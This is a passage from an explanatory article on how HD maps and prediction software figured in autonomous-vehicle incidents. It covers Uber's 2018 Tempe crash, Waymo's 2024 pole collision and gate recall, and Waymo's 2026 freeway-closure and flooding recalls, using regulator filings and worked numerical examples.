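The street's design was also inconsistent. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, but a decorative brick surface there looked like a footpath, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. The nearest crosswalks were 116 m to the north and more than 800 m to the south. In a statement attached to the final report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks. That figure doesn't measure how often people cross there, but it shows that Uber's assumption left out the situation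 in which most pedestrians die.

### The causes the Board named

The NTSB's statement of probable cause attributes the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and does not mention the map. Records show that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up again until one second before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

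The braking design was a separate problem. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it had also ruled out hard braking when that could only soften a collision. By the time the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and could not stop in time within its braking limits. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within those limits would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph.

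Volvo's own emergency braking might have done much more, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Even so, they show that a car could have responded to Herzberg without first using the road layout to infer where she was going.

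The Board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division, which had no formal safety plan and no dedicated operational safety manager. The division had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using phones. The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

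The Board treated the prediction failure in its findings as a known kind of limitation that Uber did not manage. That seems fair, because developers expect an experimental ADS to make mistakes, and Uber had removed or weakened several of the safeguards that could have caught this one.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to soften a crash, and left Volvo's system switched on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

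Uber reran the sensor data from Tempe through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. It had also changed several parts of the software at once, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from the new jaywalking goal and how much from better classification or the retained history.

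### Mapped crosswalks in current prediction models

Prediction models still use mapped crosswalks, but usually as one input among several. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2025), based on work done largely at Waymo, describes the usual arrangement. The model receives lane shapes, road boundaries, crosswalks and traffic lights, along with each road user's type, position, speed and heading over the past second or two. It then predicts several possible paths and gives each a probability. It learns from recorded traffic how much weight to give a crosswalk, so nobody has to write a rule about who may cross where. But the road user's type is still an input, so a wrong classification could distort the prediction.

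The group added a language model that answers questions about camera images. For each pedestrian, it chooses the person's likely action over the next three seconds from options that include jaywalking. The prediction model learns how much weight to give the answer. On Waymo's public dataset, this cut the average error of the best predicted path by about 2%, from 0.539 m to 0.528 m. On the hardest 10% of scenes, the error fell by 8%. These averages don't isolate jaywalkers. The language model was also too slow to run in real time, although some of the benefit remained when its answers arrived two seconds late.

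Other researchers give the model a crossing zone as context. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) predicts the next 2.4 seconds of a pedestrian's movement from the previous 1.6 seconds, crossing zones and the time left before a collision with a vehicle. The extra information can reduce large errors, but the data came from a single intersection, so they can't show how the method would handle someone crossing far from any marked zone, as Herzberg was.

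Predicting early enough also remains difficult. *GLANCE-LT* (2026) estimates that a vehicle needs two to four seconds of warning, and its review found few studies that test predictions more than two seconds ahead. In Tempe, a prediction made less than two seconds ahead would have come too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits.

Developers have a good reason to keep using maps for prediction. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which carefully made HD maps consistently gave better predictions than maps drawn live by the vehicle or no map at all. But *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that most prediction models allow for uncertainty about what people will do while treating the map as certain. If the map is wrong, the model can make a confident but wrong prediction.

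Gaps in the map cause similar problems. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) attributes some of its model's failures to driveways missing from the map data. When a car slows and turns into an unmapped driveway, the model has much the same problem as Uber's software had in Tempe, because the mapped road gives it no reason to expect a road user to go there.

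## Waymo's collision with a utility pole in Phoenix, 2024

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. Waymo listed the map as defective, whereas nobody reported a map error after the Tempe crash or the San Francisco blackout.

The car was on its way to pick up a visitor to the city, who heard the crash while waiting, according to 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*. Wessling (2024) writes in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* that wooden poles line both sides of the alley and stand level with the road instead of on a kerb. Yellow stripes along each side mark the path for vehicles.

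Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA. According to Waymo's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), the crash happened at 11:47 am in clear weather, within the car's operational design domain. The car was pulling over at 8 mph when its front hit a pole on the right side of the alley.

At 8 mph, or about 3.6 m/s, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² stops in about 2.1 m, and a half-second delay before braking adds 1.8 m. The Waymo car could therefore have avoided the pole even if its software had first reacted 4 m from it. In Uber's Tempe crash, the software recognized the emergency too late for the car to stop.

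### Four conditions for a collision

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
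4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The first condition was that the map showed no hard road edge beside the pole, so the map did not keep the car away from it. *Road Edge*, from the documentation for the programming library py123d, follows Waymo's specification in treating a road edge as a physical boundary, such as one that separates a car from other traffic. If the map had shown a hard edge there, the software would presumably have kept the car on the correct side of it, whatever score it gave the pole.

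Road edges matter here because the map may not list poles as obstacles. Waymo's *Motion* describes the maps that the company publishes for researchers, which contain lane centres, lane and road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs and driveway entrances, but no poles. The maps in its robotaxis may hold more. On an ordinary street, leaving out utility poles makes little difference because they stand behind a mapped kerb that the car avoids. An alley paved from wall to wall has no kerb, so a mapper who recorded only where the paving ends would draw the road edge along the garages and leave the poles inside the driveable area.

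The third condition was that the car was pulling over, which took it towards the side of the alley where the pole stood. It would have passed the pole safely if it had driven down the middle.

The fourth condition is a matter of luck. If a bin or a parked car had stood next to the pole, the robotaxi would have steered around it and missed the pole too. Obstacles like these may have prevented earlier collisions and so helped to hide the problem.

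### What the damage score measures

Waymo's recall report does not define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm the car would do by hitting an object. An automated driving system needs such an estimate because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag risks being hit from behind.

The closest public description is a Waymo patent application, *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018). The software it describes first sets aside vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then picks out objects in the car's expected path. If the stored map does not include an object, the software can pass its size, shape, texture and other measurements to a classifier, which estimates how likely it is that the car can drive over the object without damage. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the car keeps to its path.

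The classifier learns partly from examples of how cars responded to objects. The training data labels an object as safe to drive over if cars drove over it, and as not safe to drive over if they slowed or steered around it. The categories can overlap. In one illustration, the classifier rates a squirrel as 5% likely to be safe to drive over, 95% likely not to be, and 80% likely to move away by itself.

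A patent application is not evidence of what software Waymo's cars were running in 2024. This one also suggests that objects near bumper height need not go to the classifier, since a car should not drive over them. With that filter, a utility pole would never have received a score, so either Waymo's cars did not use such a filter or the damage score worked differently.

The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) proposes a simpler explanation, in which the software correctly identified the utility pole but some setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. The post presents the faulty setting as speculation, and Waymo's filing neither confirms it nor rules it out. Either way, the car detected the pole, because the software cannot score an object it has not detected.

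According to the same post, there was no mapping error, because the whole surface of the alley is driveable apart from the poles. On this view, changing the map was a workaround. A hard edge drawn across open paving does not mark a physical boundary and works more like an instruction to keep away. But Waymo described its mapping work as ensuring that the map met the company's specifications near poles, so by that standard the map was incomplete. A spokesperson also told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue".

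The post has better support for its view that the software fault was more serious than the edge missing from the map. Software needs a mapped edge to avoid poles safely only if it underrates them as obstacles.

### When two safeguards fail together

The map edge and the damage score were redundant, meaning that either could have prevented the crash if it had worked. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million times. But if the same circumstances make both more likely to fail, multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

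Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet passes a million poles, of which 999,000 stand behind kerbs and 1,000 stand level with the paving in alleys. The map is missing the road edge at one in 10,000 of the poles behind kerbs, and the software gives poles there too low a damage score at the same rate. In the alleys, the map is missing the edge at half the poles, and the software gives one pole in five too low a score.

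| Position of the pole | Poles | No edge in the map | Low damage score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a kerb | 999,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Level with the alley | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| All poles | 1,000,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 |

In this example, both safeguards fail at 100 poles in every million. That is more than 500 times the 0.18 in a million found by multiplying the overall failure rates, 600 in a million and 300 in a million. Within each group of poles the two failures are independent, so the whole difference comes from the alleys, which make both failures common.

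The other two conditions reduce the number of collisions. If the car's path runs into one in 50 of those 100 poles, and half of the poles have nothing else beside them, the fleet has one collision for every million poles it passes. This calculation again assumes the conditions are independent, which is doubtful because a car picking someone up in an alley has to pull to the side, where the poles are.

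Waymo did not report the cause of the defect, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely its two safeguards were linked. An alley could defeat both, for example by having no kerb for a mapper to trace and having poles on paved ground, where training data probably contains few of them. A classifier trained mostly on bags, branches and scrap metal on the road may score a pole there inaccurately.

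The second possibility is that the map affects the score directly. In the patent application's design, the software can reserve the classifier for objects missing from the map, and the map deliberately leaves out temporary things such as road debris. A permanent pole missing from the map would therefore go to a classifier meant for debris. The classifier would act as a safeguard only where the map had failed, so its accuracy on the unusual objects that mappers miss would matter more than its average accuracy over all objects.

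Redundancy can also hide a fault, because where the map has a hard edge, the car stays away from the pole even if the damage score is wrong. This may help answer the blog post's question of how such an error got through peer review, simulation and road testing. A company could look for these errors by replaying recorded drives without the map's hard edges and checking whether the software would still avoid every pole.

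### Two remedies in sixteen days

Waymo began updating the map on the day of the crash. A safety committee took over the analysis the next day and oversaw two fixes. Between 29 May and 3 June, Waymo installed a software update in every affected vehicle to improve its response to poles and similar permanent objects. Waymo also added the missing hard edges to the map, and the whole fleet was using the new version by 6 June. According to Wessling, Waymo installed the updates at the depot that its cars regularly return to, not over the air.

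Updating both the map and the software was sensible. Suppose that, in the invented example, the map update cuts the number of alley poles without an edge from 500 to 5, and the software update cuts the number with low scores from 200 to 2. Either update alone leaves about one alley pole where both safeguards fail, while the two together leave about 0.01.

The fixes also have different weaknesses. The map update protects the car only near poles that Waymo has found, so it doesn't help with poles installed after the update. The software update should help with those too, but only if the software scores each new object correctly. The software update seems more important because it applies wherever the car goes.

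The two fixes don't prevent every collision with a pole. A June 2026 crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo car reversing into one in a Phoenix car park at 1 mph, though the report doesn't mention the map.

In its recall, Waymo treated the map as a piece of equipment with a version date. On 5 June, its Safety Board decided that the "combination of software and map" called for a report to NHTSA, and the company identified the cars to recall by checking which map each one carried. It estimated that all 672 vehicles had the defect. An omission in a shared map is present in every car that uses it, whereas a badly made brake part may affect only some cars. The omission is dangerous only to cars that drive to the place concerned.

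NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), gives the map less prominence. It refers to "map software", classifies the recall under software and mentions only a software update as the remedy. Someone who read only that letter could miss that the map was incomplete.

### Gates and chains

In May 2025 Waymo filed another recall because its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers that they should have avoided. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had listed seven of them, from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last of which happened on 11 December 2024.

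The filing does not describe each collision, but other crash reports show what they were probably like. In May 2024, according to a report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo car leaving a Phoenix car park at night hit a rope hanging across the entrance at 3 mph. Another report on the site, from the same month, describes a car that hit a partly open gate at 2 mph while turning into a driveway to drop off a passenger.

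| | Pole recall, 2024 | Gates and chains recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 672 | 1,212 |
| Collisions described | 1 | 16 |
| Equipment recalled | Software and map | Software |
| Whole fleet updated by | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Report filed | 10 June 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

Waymo does not cite the map as a cause in the second recall. It attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection, but does not give the number of each, so it is unclear whether the cars mostly missed the barriers or mostly detected them and drove on. The only remedy was new software, which Waymo began releasing on 7 November 2024. Waymo wrote that it had identified the problem and was already working on updates when the federal investigation began. It also wrote that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but published no collision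 rates to support this.

A plausible reason for the difference between the recalls is that a utility pole is permanent, so a map can protect a car from it, while a chain across a car park entrance may be up at night and down in the morning. An HD map can show the entrance correctly without showing whether the chain is up, so the car has to detect the chain with its sensors, as it does the colour of a traffic light. Because the map adds no second safeguard, if the software misses one closed chain in 1,000, the car will hit about one in 1,000 of those it approaches, unless something else makes it stop.

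Still, the map could have contributed without containing an error. The route planner may send a car through an entrance because the map shows a driveway there, and if the map doesn't mark a gate, it doesn't prompt the software to check for a closed one. Waymo could map gates and chains, as it does traffic lights, and require the sensors to confirm that the way is open before the car enters. The filing does not mention this change, and it would not help with a barrier put up after the survey, a problem that returned in Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes and flooded roads.

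### How the federal investigation ended

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records that the agency opened the case on 13 May 2024 over 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Ten days later, in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), the agency added the Phoenix collision to the list and asked Waymo to explain its software's decisions in each incident. The agency wrote that several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

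In a longer letter the following month, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo how it chooses which roads and private properties to map and how it ensures that its cars have permission to drive on gated property. It also asked how the company limits the effect of traffic control devices that someone moves after the mapping is done. NHTSA defined these devices to include gates and chains that control traffic on private property. The questions show that the agency considered maps a possible factor in the collisions, but not that maps caused any of them. Neither recall report answers the questions.

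The agency closed the case in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then it had counted 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). The increase from 22 incidents is hard to interpret because the fleet had grown from an estimated 444 vehicles to more than 1,500, and NHTSA had asked Waymo for every similar incident since July 2021. The totals also do not account for miles driven or separate crashes by cause, so they cannot show whether the cars were getting better at avoiding fixed objects, or how many of the 109 crashes involved something the map could have included.

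## Waymo on closed freeway lanes and flooded roads, 2026

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times, and one drove into floodwater. Waymo has not said that a map error caused any of these events. An HD map records the permanent road, so even a correct map would normally show all of these roads as open and, as with the chains across car park entrances, would not have been enough to keep the cars out.

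### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. In the recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo describes these zones as "pre-planned", meaning the closures were scheduled before the cars arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its cars' awareness of and response to closures.

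On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). In a post reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". This is one passenger's account, but Waymo's eventual fix included a better response to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

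The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

### Why a car would drive between cones

Waymo left the recall form's box for the cause of the defect empty. In its description of the defect, Waymo wrote that the cars failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It gave both reasons for the Bay Area events, but for the Phoenix events it mentioned only that the cars did not recognize the ramp closure signs.

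Recognizing a closure is harder at freeway speed. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 155 m to stop. At that distance, a 0.7 m traffic cone is about 9 pixels tall in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and trucks may hide some of the cones. US guidance also lets crews place cones about 40 m apart along a closed lane on a 65 mph road. A car covers that gap in 1.4 seconds and could easily drive through it, so the software has to infer a barrier from a few separate objects.

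The second reason is how the software sets priorities when it chooses between paths. A common method is to give each possible path a penalty and take the path with the lowest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 100 for driving into a closed lane and 30 for staying beside a lorry that is drifting across a merge. The permanent map shows the next lane as open, and lanes like it are closed only one time in 1,000. The camera then picks up a few half-hidden cones, which are 200 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. The odds of a closure are now 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%, so the expected penalty for moving over is about 17. That is less than 30, so the car drives between the cones.

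Any of three changes would keep this car out of the closed lane:

1. Better recognition. If the evidence from the cones were 2,000 times as likely in a closed lane, the probability of a closure would be 67% and the expected cost 67.
2. A higher penalty. If entering a closed lane cost 300 instead of 100, the expected cost would be 50 even with the same weak evidence.
3. Advance notice. If the car had a closure notice of a kind that is right nine times in ten, the odds before it saw any cones would be 9 to 1. With the cones, they would be 1,800 to 1.

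Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its planner works this way, but the example shows why the company may have struggled to separate its two reasons. A planner can choose the same manoeuvre because it estimates the danger as low or because it gives the danger a low penalty.

### The remedy and the return to freeways

The first version of the recall report, submitted on 17 June and also published by NHTSA, listed only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify pre-planned zones and reduce the chance of entering them, and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. These changes cover all three of the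 routes above.

NHTSA (2026) classified the recall under software in its reply to Waymo. Neither that reply nor Waymo's two reports list the map as a defective component, although Waymo did list it as one after its collision with the Phoenix utility pole.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It wrote that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but press reports put the return more than a month later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July. The next day, KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) listed Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Barmann expected robotaxis back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

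Both dates can be right if Waymo returned in stages. "Freeway operations" could include trips without paying passengers, or a few routes in one city, with public rides following about five weeks later. The report does not say who was in the cars in June, so this is an inference.

### The November ban

The improvements did not last. Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo had made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). In the three events after that update, cars drove into lanes that crews had marked as closed with cones.

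By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars, was close to acting. It cited an incident in which three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another in which a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

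Sources disagree about when this happened. Potter and Popa date the Burlingame event to 5 November and the I-280 event to 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, puts both in the previous week, which would fit better with the 9 November date that Waymo's recall documents give for three cars entering a closure. Either three cars entered a closure on two occasions within five days, or some of the dates are wrong. Either way, the recall documents show that cars were still entering closed lanes after the 6 November update.

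The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It applied to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and had continued to do so after the restriction and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The company must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

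Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applies only within the state. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and its robotaxis still carry passengers on surface streets, where Waymo reports more than half a million trips a week.

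Waymo replied that the Route 101 event caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it in "unusual circumstances". A second recall filed that day concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

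Fifteen of the 24 entries in Waymo's two freeway recalls are from just three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November), so "isolated" describes the dates poorly. Clustering is expected if the cars run the same software and meet the same closure, because a closure that one car fails to recognize will probably be missed by the next. The first car could warn the others by uploading the differences it finds between the road and its map, but only if it recognizes the closure.

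It is still hard to tell how common the problem was, because Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars handled correctly over the same months. The DMV's concern doesn't depend only on how often it happened, since each entry into a closure put a fast-moving car among people on foot.

As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix for the closed-lane defect, and freeway rides were still on hold. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) cites Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge, who observed that the industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across oncoming traffic. In a freeway closure, however, the main difficulty is understanding the road itself rather than dealing with other road users, and at freeway speed the car has little time to correct a mistake.

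### How closure data could reach a car

Road agencies usually learn of planned work before it starts, because contractors ask to close certain lanes between certain hours and the agency records the closure. California's state road department, Caltrans, records closures in its Lane Closure System, where crews also report when they set up and remove each one.

Agencies used to publish such records each in their own way, or not at all, so the US Department of Transportation worked with state agencies and companies to develop a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. An entry gives the work zone's location as a line on a map, the direction of travel, and the start and end times. It can also give the status of each lane, counted from the left, any reduced speed limit, and whether workers are present.

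A robotaxi company could use an entry like this:

1. Its servers download the feed every few minutes and drop the entries that have expired.
2. Software matches each entry to particular lanes and ramps in the HD map.
3. It marks them as closed for the stated hours, in a temporary layer that leaves the permanent map unchanged.
4. Each car receives the layer. Its route planner avoids the closed lanes, and its perception software expects cones and workers nearby.

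Matching the feed to the HD map is a likely source of errors. If an agency leaves the carpool lane out of its count and the HD map includes it, "lane 3" in the feed is lane 4 in the map. The car would then avoid an open lane and treat the closed one as open. The line in the feed may also be accurate enough to identify the road but not to show exactly where the cones begin.

The scheduled times may be wrong too. Suppose a crew has permission to close a lane from 9 pm to 5 am, but puts its cones out at 10 pm and collects them at 5:40 am. A car that relies on the schedule would stay out of an open lane for an hour in the evening, which does little harm. For 40 minutes in the morning, it would expect the lane to be open while the cones were still there. If 20 robotaxis an hour use that stretch, about 13 would arrive in those 40 minutes. Prompt reports from crews on site would fix this.

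The format has separate flags for whether anyone has verified the start time, the end time and the two ends of the work zone, which suggests the planned values are not always dependable. Publishing a feed is voluntary, so coverage varies by agency, and a feed can leave out emergency repairs or crews that move along the road as they work. Neither of Waymo's 2026 filings on freeways gives a figure for how many closures the company's data misses, or mentions which feeds the company uses.

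The filings show only that the Phoenix closures were planned and that the cars entered them anyway. Either information about the closures didn't reach the cars, or it did and they took the ramp anyway. Waymo's remedy is consistent with both explanations, because it aimed to "better identify" pre-planned zones and to reduce the chance of entering them. KSTE reported that the update improved the cars' routing, which suggests the second explanation. The cars also failed to recognize the signs at the ramp, which should have stopped them even without advance data about the closures.

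The November events also show the limits of advance data:

| What closed the road | Could a car have had notice? | What it had to recognize on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April | Yes, the closures were pre-planned | Ramp closure signs |
| Bay Area lanes, 18 May | Possibly; Waymo did not state whether the work was planned | Cones |
| US 101 near Burlingame, November | Possibly; the DMV described an active construction closure | A construction closure |
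| Traffic break on I-280, November | Probably not, unless police had sent an alert | Moving police vehicles |
| Flooded road, 20 April | Only as a forecast of risk | Water |

In a police traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, so the closure has no fixed place on a map. Agencies could broadcast an alert, but a car that needs the alert would be in trouble whenever officers had no time to send it.

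A sensible rule is that an entry in the feed should make the car more cautious, but a missing entry should not affect its behavior, because the feed is incomplete. If a missing entry made the software more confident that a lane was open, the car would respond less strongly to real cones, and the gap in the feed would do harm in the same way as a map that omits a hazard.

Used like this, even imperfect data could help a great deal. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 closures, its cars fail to recognize one in 100, and the feed lists 95% of all closures. If the two failures are independent, the feed reduces the number of closures the cars drive into from 100 to 5. The true benefit is probably smaller. A crew working at short notice may be less likely both to file the closure in advance and to mark it clearly, so the two failures may be linked, as they may have been at the Phoenix pole.

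### A flooded road in April

On 20 April 2026, the day Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix closures, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which does not name the city, Waymo wrote that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow down for such water on higher-speed roads without stopping. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

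Unlike the cars that missed closure signs in Phoenix, this one detected the hazard. Waymo left the box for the cause empty in this report as well, so it is unknown why the car drove on. One plausible explanation is that the car slowed down as a compromise because it couldn't tell whether the water was a puddle or a flood. Slowing down lets a car cross a puddle safely without stopping in front of faster traffic, but it doesn't make deep, moving water safe to cross, since about 30 cm of fast-moving water can carry away a small car.

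Flood depth is hard to measure because cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water much better than the road beneath it. An HD map could help because it stores the height of the road. Suppose the car finds where the water's edge meets the road, and the map puts that point at 100.0 m and the lowest point of the dip at 99.4 m. The water at the lowest point is then about 0.6 m deep. A constant error in the map's heights cancels out, since only the difference matters. The method assumes that the water is level and that the flood has not washed the road away, so it would suit a dip full of standing water better than a fast stream. Waymo has not said whether its cars estimate depth this way.

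### The map as a fence

Waymo first responded by excluding conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads from its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and "changes to the maps used by Waymo vehicles". Every affected car had these limits on the day of the event.

Waymo can mark a road as unavailable on its map even though the road exists and is in good repair. The route planner then never sends a car there, which helps when the cars have trouble recognizing a hazard or responding to it. Changing the map is also much faster than changing the driving software, which Waymo began doing about four weeks after the Bay Area closures.

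NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, describes the map update and weather limits as an interim remedy. The final remedy was still in development, and the agency required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. The interim measures lower the chance that a car reaches a flooded road, but a car that reaches one anyway may still slow down and drive into the water.

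How often that happens depends on how well the company can predict where water will collect. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 stretches of road, a heavy storm might flood 20. The company has a list of 200 stretches that are known to flood, and 16 of the 20 are on it. Closing all 200 in heavy rain keeps the cars off those 16, but also off 184 dry stretches, and it leaves four flooded stretches open. To close those four as well, the company might have to close thousands of stretches, and at some point it is simpler to stop the service.

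Waymo has since paused service in at least one city, San Francisco, after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets, according to an Engadget report linked in Binkowski (2026), *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain*, a satirical blog post of 19 November. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't show whether the cars had detected the water. But if these were ordinary city streets, the April limits would not have kept the cars off them, because those limits applied to higher-speed roads, where the first failure happened.

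Stopping all freeway driving works the same way on a larger scale. Rivers compares the two recalls because in both, Waymo removed the hazardous roads from its service while it worked on a fix. Freeways are much easier to exclude than flooded roads because a map permanently records which roads are freeways, so nobody has to forecast anything. But passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority on which no lane is closed.

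A fence that only keeps new routes off a road doesn't help a car that is already halfway along it when the rain starts. The company also needs a way to get that car out, or stop it safely, without sending it through the water. The same problem arises when officials order robotaxis out of an emergency area.

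## Tesla's list of mapped signs and its move to driving without HD maps

After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo changed its map to keep cars off risky roads. In 2016 Tesla planned something like the reverse, a list of places where its cars could safely ignore a warning because radar could mistake an overhead sign, bridge or other fixed object for an obstacle. Tesla has since dropped the radar and now argues against HD maps. Because the list had only one kind of entry, the effect each type of map error would have had is easy to work out.

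### Why radar needed a list

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. It relied mainly on a camera until Tesla announced in a blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), that the car would be able to brake based on radar without confirmation from the camera.

The announcement came four months after the first death of a driver using Autopilot (Morris, 2016, *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*). The car had hit the side of a white lorry crossing a Florida highway. Unlike radar, the vision system depended on light, and the NTSB found that it had failed to detect the lorry against a bright sky, according to Miller in *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

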